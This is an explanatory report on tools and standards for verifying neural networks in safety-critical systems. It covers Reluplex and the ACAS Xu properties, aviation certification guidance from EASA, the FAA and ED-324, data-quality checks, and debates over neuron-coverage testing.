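# Software toolchains for verifying neural networks, and why they do not yet join up for safety certification

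## What it means to verify a neural network, and how the missing toolchain was first described

Neural network verification is the use of computer programs to prove that a trained neural network behaves as required for every input in a stated range, or to find an input for which it does not. It matters most in aircraft, cars, industrial plant and medical devices, where a manufacturer has to persuade an independent authority that a product is safe. Many programs can check a network's data, test results, mathematical behaviour, compiled code or behaviour in operation. The authority needs these checks to form one body of evidence, from the written requirement to the machine in service. A toolchain is a set of tools in which the output of one is the input of the next, and no existing toolchain covers that whole process.

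### How a network computes, and why its code explains little

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. It does this in layers of nodes, where each node holds a single number. To work out the value of a node, the program multiplies the values in the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, adds one more fixed number (the bias) and applies a simple function to the total. In most of the networks that matter here this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, which introduced a verifier of that name, write the whole step for layer i as

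Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

where V is the list of node values, W the table of weights and B the list of biases. Training sets the weights and biases: an optimisation program adjusts them until the outputs fit a collection of examples, and in the networks considered here they then stay fixed.

Katz and colleagues work through a toy network with one input x, two hidden nodes and one output. The weights into the hidden nodes are 1 and −1, and both weights out of them are 1, so the output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x. They describe the output as always identical to the input, but this is true only when x is not negative, as in the example they go on to solve. It is easy to misread what the weights do even with four nodes, and with a few hundred it is impractical to work it out by reading them.

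The program that runs a neural network does not show how the network will behave. It is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and the same loop can run a network that steers well or one that steers into traffic. The two networks differ only in their weights, which no engineer wrote. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) explains why this is a problem for ordinary safety engineering. Engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, but no line of the loop and no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "do not move left if there is a car on the left".

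They also normally measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. A demanding measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome by itself. A network built on a smooth function such as the arctangent has no branches, so a single test achieves full coverage. In a ReLU network every node is a branch, and Cheng and colleagues call MC/DC intractable there because the number of possible branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of nodes. This seems a little too strong, since MC/DC does not require testing every combination. Even so, a set of tests could switch every ReLU on and off and still cover almost none of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 10⁹⁰) that 300 ReLUs allow in principle.

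Training data free of dangerous examples does not guarantee that a network will behave safely. Cheng and colleagues trained several networks of different sizes on the same data to suggest motorway manoeuvres, after checking that the data contained no dangerous leftward moves with another vehicle on the left. They then computed the largest leftward speed each network could suggest in that situation. The maximum was 0.47 metres per second for one network and 2.11 metres per second for another that was only slightly larger.

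### The verification problem

Write f for the function that the network computes, so that f(x) is the output for input x. A property pairs a condition P on inputs with a condition Q that the outputs must then satisfy. The verification problem, in the form given by Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, is to decide whether

for every x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

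A counterexample is an input for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. A verifier tries either to prove the property or to find a counterexample, and many verifiers start by searching for a counterexample. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) defines the task as finding inputs and outputs that agree with the network and meet a given set of constraints, or showing that none exist. To prove that a network is safe, the user therefore writes constraints that describe unsafe behaviour, and the verifier must show that no inputs and outputs of the network meet them.

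A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Reluplex is complete in theory, but in their tests it ran out of time on one of the ten properties and, for another property, on four of the 45 networks. A program that implements a sound algorithm may also not be sound itself, because it rounds its arithmetic.

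The property that researchers check most readily is local robustness, which means that small changes to one given input do not change the network's decision. For a given input x̂ and a small radius ε, it requires that

for every x, ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ decision(f(x)) = decision(f(x̂)).

The expression ‖x − x̂‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value. Cordeiro and colleagues use a variant in which the outputs may differ by at most a small amount δ: ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ. Katz and colleagues tested robustness at five points of one network. At one point they found a counterexample for a radius of 0.05 and a proof for 0.025, so the limit lies between the two. At another, they proved that the decision held at 0.1, though the proof took four hours. Part of the appeal of robustness is that nobody has to specify the right decision, but its weakness is that a network can meet the requirement at x̂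 even if its decision there is wrong.

Verification is easily confused with testing, run-time monitoring and certification. Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with what engineers expect. Formal verification proves that a property holds for all the inputs in a region, or produces a counterexample. Run-time monitoring checks the system while it operates and triggers a warning or a fallback when something leaves its permitted range. Certification is an authority's decision that the evidence as a whole meets the rules for that kind of product.

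### ACAS Xu and its Property 3

The standard example in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It is one version of a planned successor to the warning system that large airliners carry today. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified avionics hardware had enough memory. They then tried replacing the table with neural networks, and an early prototype of 45 networks fits in under three megabytes.

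Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories, with the lowest score marking the best action: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. Each network has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLUs in all.

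Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that no number of simulations can rule out a fault in a network whose inputs vary continuously, and they checked ten properties instead. Under property 3, the network must not advise clear of conflict if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. P limits the distance to between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the angle to the intruder to within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and the intruder's heading to almost exactly opposite the aircraft's. It also requires the aircraft to be flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Q is the condition that clear of conflict does not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks on which they tried it, in just under eight hours of computing. They left out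 the three networks for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and at least 60 seconds until the loss of vertical separation, presumably because clear of conflict can be the right answer there.

The numerical property covers far fewer situations than its description in words. At those speeds and distances the two aircraft are less than a second from meeting, so the proof does not cover an intruder that is dead ahead and two miles away. A verifier cannot detect this gap because it receives only the numbers.

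Property 2 requires that the clear-of-conflict advisory never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. A counterexample can come from a fault in the property rather than in the network, and only someone who knows the aircraft can tell which.

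### The review of 2019

Zhang and Li (2019) systematically surveyed this work in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, searching six digital libraries for papers published from January 2011 to November 2018. They found 950 papers after removing duplicates, cut these to 27 in successive rounds of reading, and added 56 by following up references. The field was young. Of the resulting 83 papers, 68 dated from 2016 or later and 25 were preprints. Among the 79 that presented a detailed method or tool, 31 were about making networks easier to interpret, and only 13, including the Reluplex paper, were mainly about assuring safety properties.

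Zhang and Li then compared the papers with IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, whose part 3 sets out a software lifecycle. They considered four of its phases: architecture design, module testing and integration, integration with the hardware, and software verification. For each phase, their table lists the qualities the standard requires, the papers relevant to each quality, and the remaining challenges. Several rows are empty. For instance, no paper dealt with defence against a single cause that makes several parts fail together, or with a precisely defined test configuration.

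The table lists a "lack of integrated computer-aided toolchains to support the verification activities" among the remaining challenges. This is an early statement of the problem, and the table lists it for only one paper, *Computer-Aided Design for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (O'Kelly, Abbas and Mangharam, 2017). That paper is one of just two in the "verifiable and testable design" category, under architecture design.

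That study is about testing driving scenarios. O'Kelly and colleagues built a system called AVCAD, in which an engineer describes a scenario such as joining a motorway. AVCAD passes the description to two programs, one that searches for failures by simulation and one that analyses the scenario exhaustively, and it can replay any failure as a video. In the motorway case, the simulation search exposed a flawed speed controller within eight seconds, while the exhaustive tool took more than five hours to report a problem. Only the exhaustive tool could prove part of the scenario safe, which it did in about three minutes. AVCAD's only neural network replaces the component that plans the car's path, because the exhaustive tool could not handle the original calculation. The study does not verify that network separately.

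The remark about missing toolchains seems to come from a paper by O'Kelly and colleagues that itself presents a toolchain, AVCAD. They wanted car developers to have the kind of "coherent toolchain" for design and checking that chip designers have long had, and they offered AVCAD as an example. Ehlers, who wrote the other paper in the category, also released a toolchain, which turned networks trained with the Caffe software into models that his verifier could read. Each toolchain did little beyond its own task. The table entry probably means that pieces existed but nothing joined them across the lifecycle. Zhang and Li were not searching specifically for toolchains, so their review is weak evidence that nobody had built a better one.

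Zhang and Li's broader finding draws on all 83 papers and deserves more weight. They found no strong connections between the methods for testing and verifying networks and the relevant safety standards, IEC 61508 and its adaptation for road vehicles, ISO 26262. IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods for systems with demanding safety levels, but the version then in force did not recommend AI techniques. A developer who had proved something about a network would have struggled to say which of the standard's requirements the proof met. Zhang and Li also reported that industry had no comprehensive, standardised framework for verifying the safety of such software and still relied mainly on testing whole vehicles from the outside.

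This was the position in 2019, and part of it is out of date. By 2025 there were more than a dozen verifiers, with common file formats and a yearly competition. But Cordeiro and colleagues, several of whom build these tools, still drew a diagram of the field with important connections missing. Their account is better evidence that the toolchain is incomplete than one cell in a table.

### The links a complete chain would need

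Following Property 3 from the engineers who want it to an aircraft in flight gives a list of the links:

1. Engineers have to turn "directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft" into limits on distance, angle and speed, and give a reason for each number.
2. The training data, and the training itself, should aim at the same property that the verifier will check later.
3. The network and the property have to reach the verifier in files that mean the same thing to every tool.
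4. The verifier should produce a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check.
5. The proof concerns a mathematical function, whereas the aircraft runs compiled code with rounded arithmetic, so something has to carry the result from one to the other.
6. A fact about advisories has to become a fact about aircraft staying apart, which requires a model of how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left this step to future work.
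7. In flight, a monitor should detect inputs outside the conditions that the evidence covers.
8. The certification authority needs to be able to follow all of this back to the original requirement, and to do so again each time the developers retrain the network.

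## The steps of development and the evidence that certification asks for

Aviation authorities can already trace the evidence for ordinary aircraft software from the program back to the original requirement. They rely on a standard called DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. Aviation bodies are now writing an equivalent for neural networks, and their drafts set out the evidence that a toolchain would have to supply at each step of development.

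### Why DO-178C does not carry over

Under DO-178C, developers break a system's requirements down into software requirements, then into detailed low-level requirements, and write the code from those. They record the links so that they can trace every requirement to code and every piece of code back to a requirement. They also derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. If the tests missed some code, either it has no requirement behind it or nobody tested the requirement properly, so the measurement helps developers find behaviour that isn't in the requirements.

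The amount of evidence depends on the design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where one would have no effect on safety. Only level A requires MC/DC, the coverage measure that is problematic for ReLU networks.

A trained network breaks the chain of links in the middle. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, attributes this to the fact that a training program produces the network's low-level design, whereas people write a conventional program's low-level design for other people to read. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that coverage measures also lose their value. A network that reacts dangerously to one rare input has no extra code for these measures to expose.

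DO-178C still works for the code that implements a trained network. If developers treat the finished weights as the specification, they can trace the code to them and test that it correctly computes the network those weights define. This does not cover the step from the requirement to the weights, which is the subject of most of the new guidance.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements and design run down the left side, and tests run up the right, each checking the step opposite. In Issue 2 of its AI Concept Paper (March 2024), EASA adds a V for learning, which makes a W. In the first V, developers set requirements, prepare data, and train and verify the model. In the second, they implement the trained model in software or hardware and verify it again. EASA sets numbered objectives for each step and suggests ways to meet them. The guidance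 covers only networks whose weights stay fixed after approval.

EASA mentions methods more often than tools, so the last column of this table shows the kind of tool that could produce each item.

| Step | What goes in | Evidence that comes out | Kind of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operational design domain | System requirements; description of how people will use the system | Requirements for the network; operating parameters with their ranges; data quality requirements | Requirements database; editor for domain descriptions |
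| Data management | Data quality requirements; raw data | Separate training, validation and test sets; records of origin; checks on completeness | Data versioning, labelling and coverage tools |
| Training | Training and validation sets; choice of architecture and learning algorithm | Trained weights; training curves; a bound on the error with new data | Training framework with a log of every run |
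| Verification of the trained model | Trained model; test set; requirements | Test results; stability and robustness results; description of the final model | Test generator; formal verifier |
| Implementation | Model description; limits on memory and time; permitted tolerances | Executable model; record of each conversion and optimisation | Model converter; compiler |
| Verification on the target hardware | Executable and trained models; test set | Comparison of the two models; evidence that properties survive; timing results | Equivalence checker; timing analyser |
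| Integration | Executable model; sensors; the rest of the system | System test results; updated safety assessment | Simulator; hardware test bench |
| Operation | Live inputs; the declared domain | Alerts; recordings; performance trends | Run-time monitor; data recorder |

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the network is meant to work. EASA distinguishes it from the operational domain of the whole system, which is usually less detailed. The ODD may include quantities that matter only to the network's sensors, such as the blur that vibration causes in a camera image. Its ranges may be narrower than the system's, or occasionally wider, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Experts then review the list of parameters and ranges for errors and omissions.

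This list has to partly replace the traceability used in DO-178C. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post on the draft of Issue 3, EASA now calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. Developers who cannot trace an output to a rule show instead that it arose inside the declared boundaries. This proxy is weak because an output can arise inside the boundaries and still be wrong.

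Two competent teams may also draw the domain's boundaries differently. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a method for deriving the domain and applies it to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that, like ACAS Xu, uses neural networks for compression. The resulting description was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task. The difference matters to a verifier because the domain is the natural outer limit for the input condition P of every property.

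The second step is to derive data requirements from the domain. Developers must record where each item came from, how accurate it is and who or what labelled it, and they must be able to reproduce every change to it. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the training or validation sets. Completeness is harder to show. EASA suggests, as one way to assess it, dividing each operating parameter into intervals, which splits the domain into boxes, and counting the data points in each box. With the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and ten intervals each, there are 100,000 boxes, and a simulator can fill them all. With 20 parameters there are 10²⁰ boxes, which is too many to fill. EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background in a camera image, and that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

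For training, EASA asks for a description of the architecture, the learning algorithm, the starting weights and the expected performance. Developers must also show that the process is repeatable, by checking how far the result changes when they alter the data slightly or start from different random weights. The hardest demand is a numerical limit on the generalisation gap G, which is the difference between the network's error rate in development and its error rate in service. The statement takes the form

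P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

which means that the gap is smaller than ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ. A classical result of statistical learning theory, which EASA quotes, gives

G < √[ (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

where n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the chosen kind of network could fit. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights and biases. Suppose, generously, that d is no larger than that, and set δ to 0.001. A million training examples then limit the gap to about 0.26, so a network that is wrong 1% of the time in development could be wrong 27% of the time in service. It would take about 1.6 billion examples to bring the limit down to 0.01.

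EASA concedes that such limits are often too loose for large models and points to others that depend only on the test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit of this kind, requires about 38,000 test examples for the same 0.01. The examples must be drawn independently from the conditions of service, which is difficult to guarantee. The result is also an average, so a network that errs 1% of the time may make all its errors in the one situation where they are fatal. A formal verifier could catch such errors because it looks for any failure within a region.

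The fourth step, verification of the trained model, is where most of today's verifiers belong. EASA asks for three kinds of results besides ordinary test performance:

- The network must meet its requirements. Reluplex's proof of Property 3 is evidence of exactly this kind, but EASA recommends testing for this objective and does not mention formal methods.
- The network must be stable, meaning that small disturbances such as sensor noise do not upset its output. Developers have to check this across the whole operational design domain.
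- The network must be robust in adverse conditions, including rare cases, inputs from outside the domain and inputs that someone has designed to mislead it. Here EASA calls formal methods "promising", though so far "limited to local evaluations".

A local robustness proof covers a small region around one input, and no practical number of such proofs can cover a whole domain with many parameters. EASA suggests a more modest use of the verifier, in which an optimisation program searches for inputs that mislead the network and the developers add them to the training data. This leaves no proof about the final network, because retraining changes the weights and any earlier proof no longer applies. EASA also warns that going back to the data may compromise the test set's independence and force the developers to collect a new one.

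Implementation starts by freezing the model. A converter removes the parts used only in training and may write the result in another format. Developers then often compress the network by deleting weights (pruning) or storing them with fewer digits (quantisation). EASA assigns any change that affects behaviour to the learning stage, so that the earlier verification covers it. Other changes, such as a different number format, can wait until implementation if the outputs stay within a tolerance that developers set in advance. After that, EASA expects to rely largely on existing guidance for airborne software and hardware. But it says graphics processors, whose internal timing can be unpredictable, will need their own guidance.

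Developers have to list the properties that should still hold after the network is converted for the target hardware, and then show that they do. EASA mentions that they could run the same test set again and get the same results. This shows agreement only at the inputs in the test set, whereas a proof like the one for Property 3 covers infinitely many inputs, and a small rounding difference could make the property fail at any of them. That is probably why EASA uses firmer wording here than for robustness and expects "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)" to be necessary.

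Engineers integrate the network with its sensors, its processor and the rest of the system in several stages. If a requirement first appears during training or implementation, EASA wants it passed back to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system, so a toolchain that only passes files forward would not be enough.

The network then enters service, where conditions can drift away from those in the training data even if the weights never change. The requirements written at the first step must already cover monitoring of the domain and of performance, detection of unfamiliar inputs, and recording. EASA told the trade publication Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that its proposed rules would make organisations define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Organisations would also have to retrain the network offline and introduce the new version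 through a controlled change process.

### Where the aviation rules stood in early December 2026

None of this was binding yet. EASA describes Issue 2 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, although it can apply the material to a particular project through a document called a Certification Review Item. Bezzecchi and colleagues also quote EASA as initially accepting only applications whose machine learning components contain nothing at level A or B.

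EASA took the first step towards formal rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes what EASA calls detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal due in 2026. The second proposal is meant to connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation, so a manufacturer would need more than the first to know how to get a particular aircraft system approved.

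EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and facts), and systems that act with little or no human involvement. The blog post by mefby also describes a proposal to lower the required assurance level by one step when an AI system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. If this proposal is adopted, some functions that cannot be approved now could become approvable.

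NPA 2025-07 is also EASA's response to the EU AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering matters such as data, records, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law. EASA's timetable therefore matters more to an aircraft maker than the Act's own. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that the Act and the aviation rules must work together coherently. For industries that the Act covers directly, the original text applied the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so the original dates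 may not hold.

The industry's own standard is late. EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, and its American partner, SAE International, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a single standard, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025 they were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 and gives the next meeting as 7 December, so the standard was still not final at the start of December 2026. The committee plans to issue supporting information and worked examples in June 2027, which developers may find as useful as the standard.

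The draft of August 2025 gives a fair idea of what the standard will require. It uses the same W-shaped process as EASA and covers requirements, data, model design, verification and implementation. It treats the network and its data processing as one unit, the machine learning constituent, which sits between the whole system and the individual software and hardware items that existing standards cover. The number of objectives a developer must meet depends on how serious a failure would be. SAE International and EUROCAE limited the first issue to supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) that takes place before deployment, and to level C and below, so developers cannot use it if the safety assessment yields level A or B. That could well exclude collision-avoidance networks, the field's standard test case, since a wrong advisory might steer two aircraft into each other.

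Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under the draft, developers cannot verify that the implemented network matches the trained one by looking at individual software or hardware items. Developers have to assess the match after integration, which affects the design of any toolchain because the network may by then be spread over several items that separate teams have built with separate tools.

### The FAA's different starting point

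The FAA began with individual products and left general rules for later. An applicant and the FAA agree case by case on how a new technology can satisfy existing regulations, and they record the agreement in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an approved issue paper for a Collins Aerospace function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. A compact neural network replaces a slower calculation, and the function is only at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. To start the process, Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its training, and supplied test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list a formal proof among this evidence. One of the colleagues, Cofer, works for Collins, so the account comes partly from the applicant, but it shows that a network can be approved under the existing process when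 its failure would have only minor effects.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA has reservations about ED-324, which it thinks concentrates on how developers build a network and too little on the finished network. In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and completeness of data. This approach might suit formal verification better than a process standard does. For instance, a verifier can calculate an upper limit on sensitivity, the change in output that follows from a small change in input, for a whole region of inputs.

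The FAA's definition of behaviour is less helpful because it counts every output inside the operational design domain as intended and every output outside it as unintended. A counterexample to Property 3 inside the domain would therefore count as intended behaviour, and engineers would need a separate requirement to identify it as a fault.

EASA's main worry about ED-324 is that it may not arrive in time to support the new European rules, and the delay from June to December suggests the worry was reasonable. If the two authorities do not converge, a manufacturer may have to prepare two bodies of evidence for the same network. Bezzecchi and two colleagues, who all work for manufacturers that would have to pay for this, think the cost would probably rule out the technology altogether.

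### Road vehicles, industrial plant and general standards

Carmakers already have a document on safety and AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full international standard needs.

Developers of safety systems for industrial plants have less guidance on AI. IEC 61511 adapts IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, to systems such as those that shut down a chemical reactor when its pressure gets too high. If developers write such a system in a general-purpose programming language, IEC 61511 refers them to the software part of IEC 61508. That part did not recommend AI techniques when Zhang and Li compared it with the research in 2019. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) addresses functional safety and AI directly, but it is a technical report, which informs developers without setting requirements.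 Its successor, ISO/IEC 22440, was still a draft in June 2026, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. The draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. A report on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, surveys both TR 5469 and the specification for cars, which suggests that other industries are borrowing what guidance they can.

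The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers only the robustness of neural networks and is not tied to any industry. Part 2 (2023) gives a methodology for using formal methods, and a draft Part 3 does the same for statistical methods. A developer can use Part 2 to plan and describe a robustness proof, but Part 2 does not settle whether an aviation or rail authority will accept that proof in place of tests.

### Which texts call for formal methods

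No aviation authority requires formal methods for neural networks. EASA comes closest because it expects that developers will need them, or something comparable, to show that properties still hold after implementation. It encourages them for robustness and recommends testing for the network's functional requirements. The evidence that the FAA accepted from Collins consisted of test results, though its case-by-case process does not prevent applicants from offering a proof. Neither SAE and EUROCAE's outline of ED-324 nor Bezzecchi and colleagues' account of it includes a requirement to use formal methods.

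The older software standards are more definite, but they were written for conventional code. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to replace some tests with proofs. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods at the second and third of its four safety integrity levels, and highly recommends them only at the fourth, the most demanding. Among the newer general texts, ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to apply formal methods to neural networks but does not require them. ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, a draft on the verification and validation of AI, describes them as one set of techniques among several.

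A manufacturer that proves a property of its network today can therefore submit the proof as supporting evidence, but it cannot count on being allowed to skip any tests.

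## Tools for checking data, testing networks and monitoring them in operation

Much of the evidence in the W-shaped process comes from measuring data, testing the network, estimating how often it will fail and monitoring it in service, rather than from proof. Each of these jobs has its own tools.

### Measuring data against the operational design domain

EASA commissioned a two-year project to try out methods that developers could use to meet its objectives, and the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports the results. The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, which sells a formal analysis tool for neural networks. The project's three test cases were transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu.

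EASA calls a dataset complete if it covers the whole operational design domain as thoroughly as the data requirements specify, and representative if the important characteristics occur in it about as often as they will in service. These aims can conflict, because a network needs many examples of a rare situation to learn it, and adding them makes the situation more common in the dataset than it is in service.

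Two checks on speech recordings gave conflicting results. The first counts recordings by attribute, such as gender or accent, and by combination of attributes, to find groups with too few examples. It found too few recordings of women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents. The consortium then compared a collection with more accents to the aviation workforce. Women made 25% of those recordings but hold only 4.9% of jobs as pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians, so the consortium scored the data as unrepresentative. A developer would have to add recordings of women to fix the first problem and remove some to fix the second. The consortium leaves such trade-offs to experts.

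For ACAS Xu the data is a table of 94,404,960 rows on a grid that spans the whole domain, which sounds complete. The consortium sorted the rows into four risk classes according to the distance between the aircraft:

| Distance | Share of rows |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 feet | 2.56% |
| 501 to 1,000 feet | 2.56% |
| 1,001 to 2,000 feet | 0% |
| Above 2,000 feet | 94.87% |

The consortium had chosen the class limits arbitrarily, blamed them for the lopsided result and warned readers not to judge the data by it. But the empty class matters for verification because it covers the distances in Property 3, 1,500 to 1,800 feet. None of the 94 million rows lies in that property's region. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified may have been trained on a different table. A network trained on this one would have to interpolate across the gap, and a proof of Property 3 would concern behaviour for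 which it had no training examples.

Photographs have no such grid, so the consortium used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most and plots each image by its position along the first two. Gaps in the plot suggest missing cases. The few pictures of lightning damage formed a tight cluster and a few scattered points, so the consortium added 20 altered copies of each picture, which largely filled the gaps. However, adding five altered copies of each dent picture changed the pattern that the original dents had formed, which may have made the dent pictures less representative. Altered copies can also fill gaps in the plot without showing any new aircraft or hangars.

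Another check compared the entropy of each image, a measure of how much information it holds, with a theoretical maximum of log₂(1024 × 768) ≈ 19.6. Typical values were about 7, and the consortium concluded that the images were simple. This conclusion is doubtful because the highest values were close to 8, the maximum for a picture with 256 shades of grey (log₂ 256 = 8). If the program worked from shades of grey, the images were near the limit.

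The MLEAP Consortium concluded that data quality management is still immature and that developers should never rely on a single method. None of the methods measured completeness or representativeness directly, and all needed an expert to interpret the results.

### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network. In most of the systems they tried, one random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons (the nodes). Their measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test:

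NCov(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

where T is the set of tests and N the set of neurons. In their own illustration a picture of a red car activates five neurons out of eight, which gives 5/8 = 0.625.

The toy network that computes the absolute value of x has two hidden neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). With t = 0, the test x = 3 activates only the first, so coverage is 0.5. Adding x = −2 brings it to 1. If the output must never exceed 10, the network breaks this requirement at x = 11, but the two tests do not detect the failure despite reaching full coverage.

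DeepXplore also generates tests, and it gets round the lack of known right answers by comparing several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an image that they all put in the same class c, picks one network j, and changes the image so as to increase

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's confidence in class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The first two terms push network j towards disagreeing with the others, the third raises coverage, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the terms' relative weights. Extra rules keep the image realistic, for instance by allowing the program only to brighten or darken it.

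Pei and colleagues ran this method on 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in all. On a laptop, it took a second or less on average to find an input that exposed wrong behaviour. One driving network correctly turned left on a road, but turned right into the guardrail when the same picture was slightly darker. The method cannot find a mistake that all the networks share, which could well happen if they were trained on the same data.

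### Does neuron coverage predict faults?

Such failures show that the search works, but not that a test set with higher coverage is better. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) examined this for neuron coverage and six later measures. They counted the faults revealed by different subsets of test inputs and calculated the Spearman correlation between that number and each measure. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. One measure, based on how far a test's neuron outputs are from those seen in training, had no statistically significant correlation with faults for any dataset or network. Overall, they concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

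Other work, including *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also casts doubt on coverage as a score for a test set. *D-Score* (2023) cites evaluations in which higher neuron coverage was associated with fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues re-examined an earlier comparison and confirmed that searches guided by coverage find fewer defects than searches that follow the gradient towards a wrong answer. But retraining on the gradient method's examples did not repair the defects that the coverage method had found. Coverage-guided searches may therefore find some defects that the gradient method misses.

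Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that coverage was never supposed to predict faults. In ordinary software, one test that exposes a bug covers less code than a large set of tests that all pass. This is a fair objection to studies that count only deliberately misleading inputs as faults. It does not make neuron coverage suitable for certification, though, because an engineer cannot trace an inactive neuron back to a requirement, as they can with unexecuted code.

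The score also depends on the threshold t. When the MLEAP Consortium applied the measure to a network for detecting lightning damage, it showed activity even in the first layer at a threshold of 0.1, but at 0.55 most of the first half of the network was inactive. The consortium advised comparing results across several thresholds. A rule requiring 90% coverage would mean little unless it also fixed t for each kind of network.

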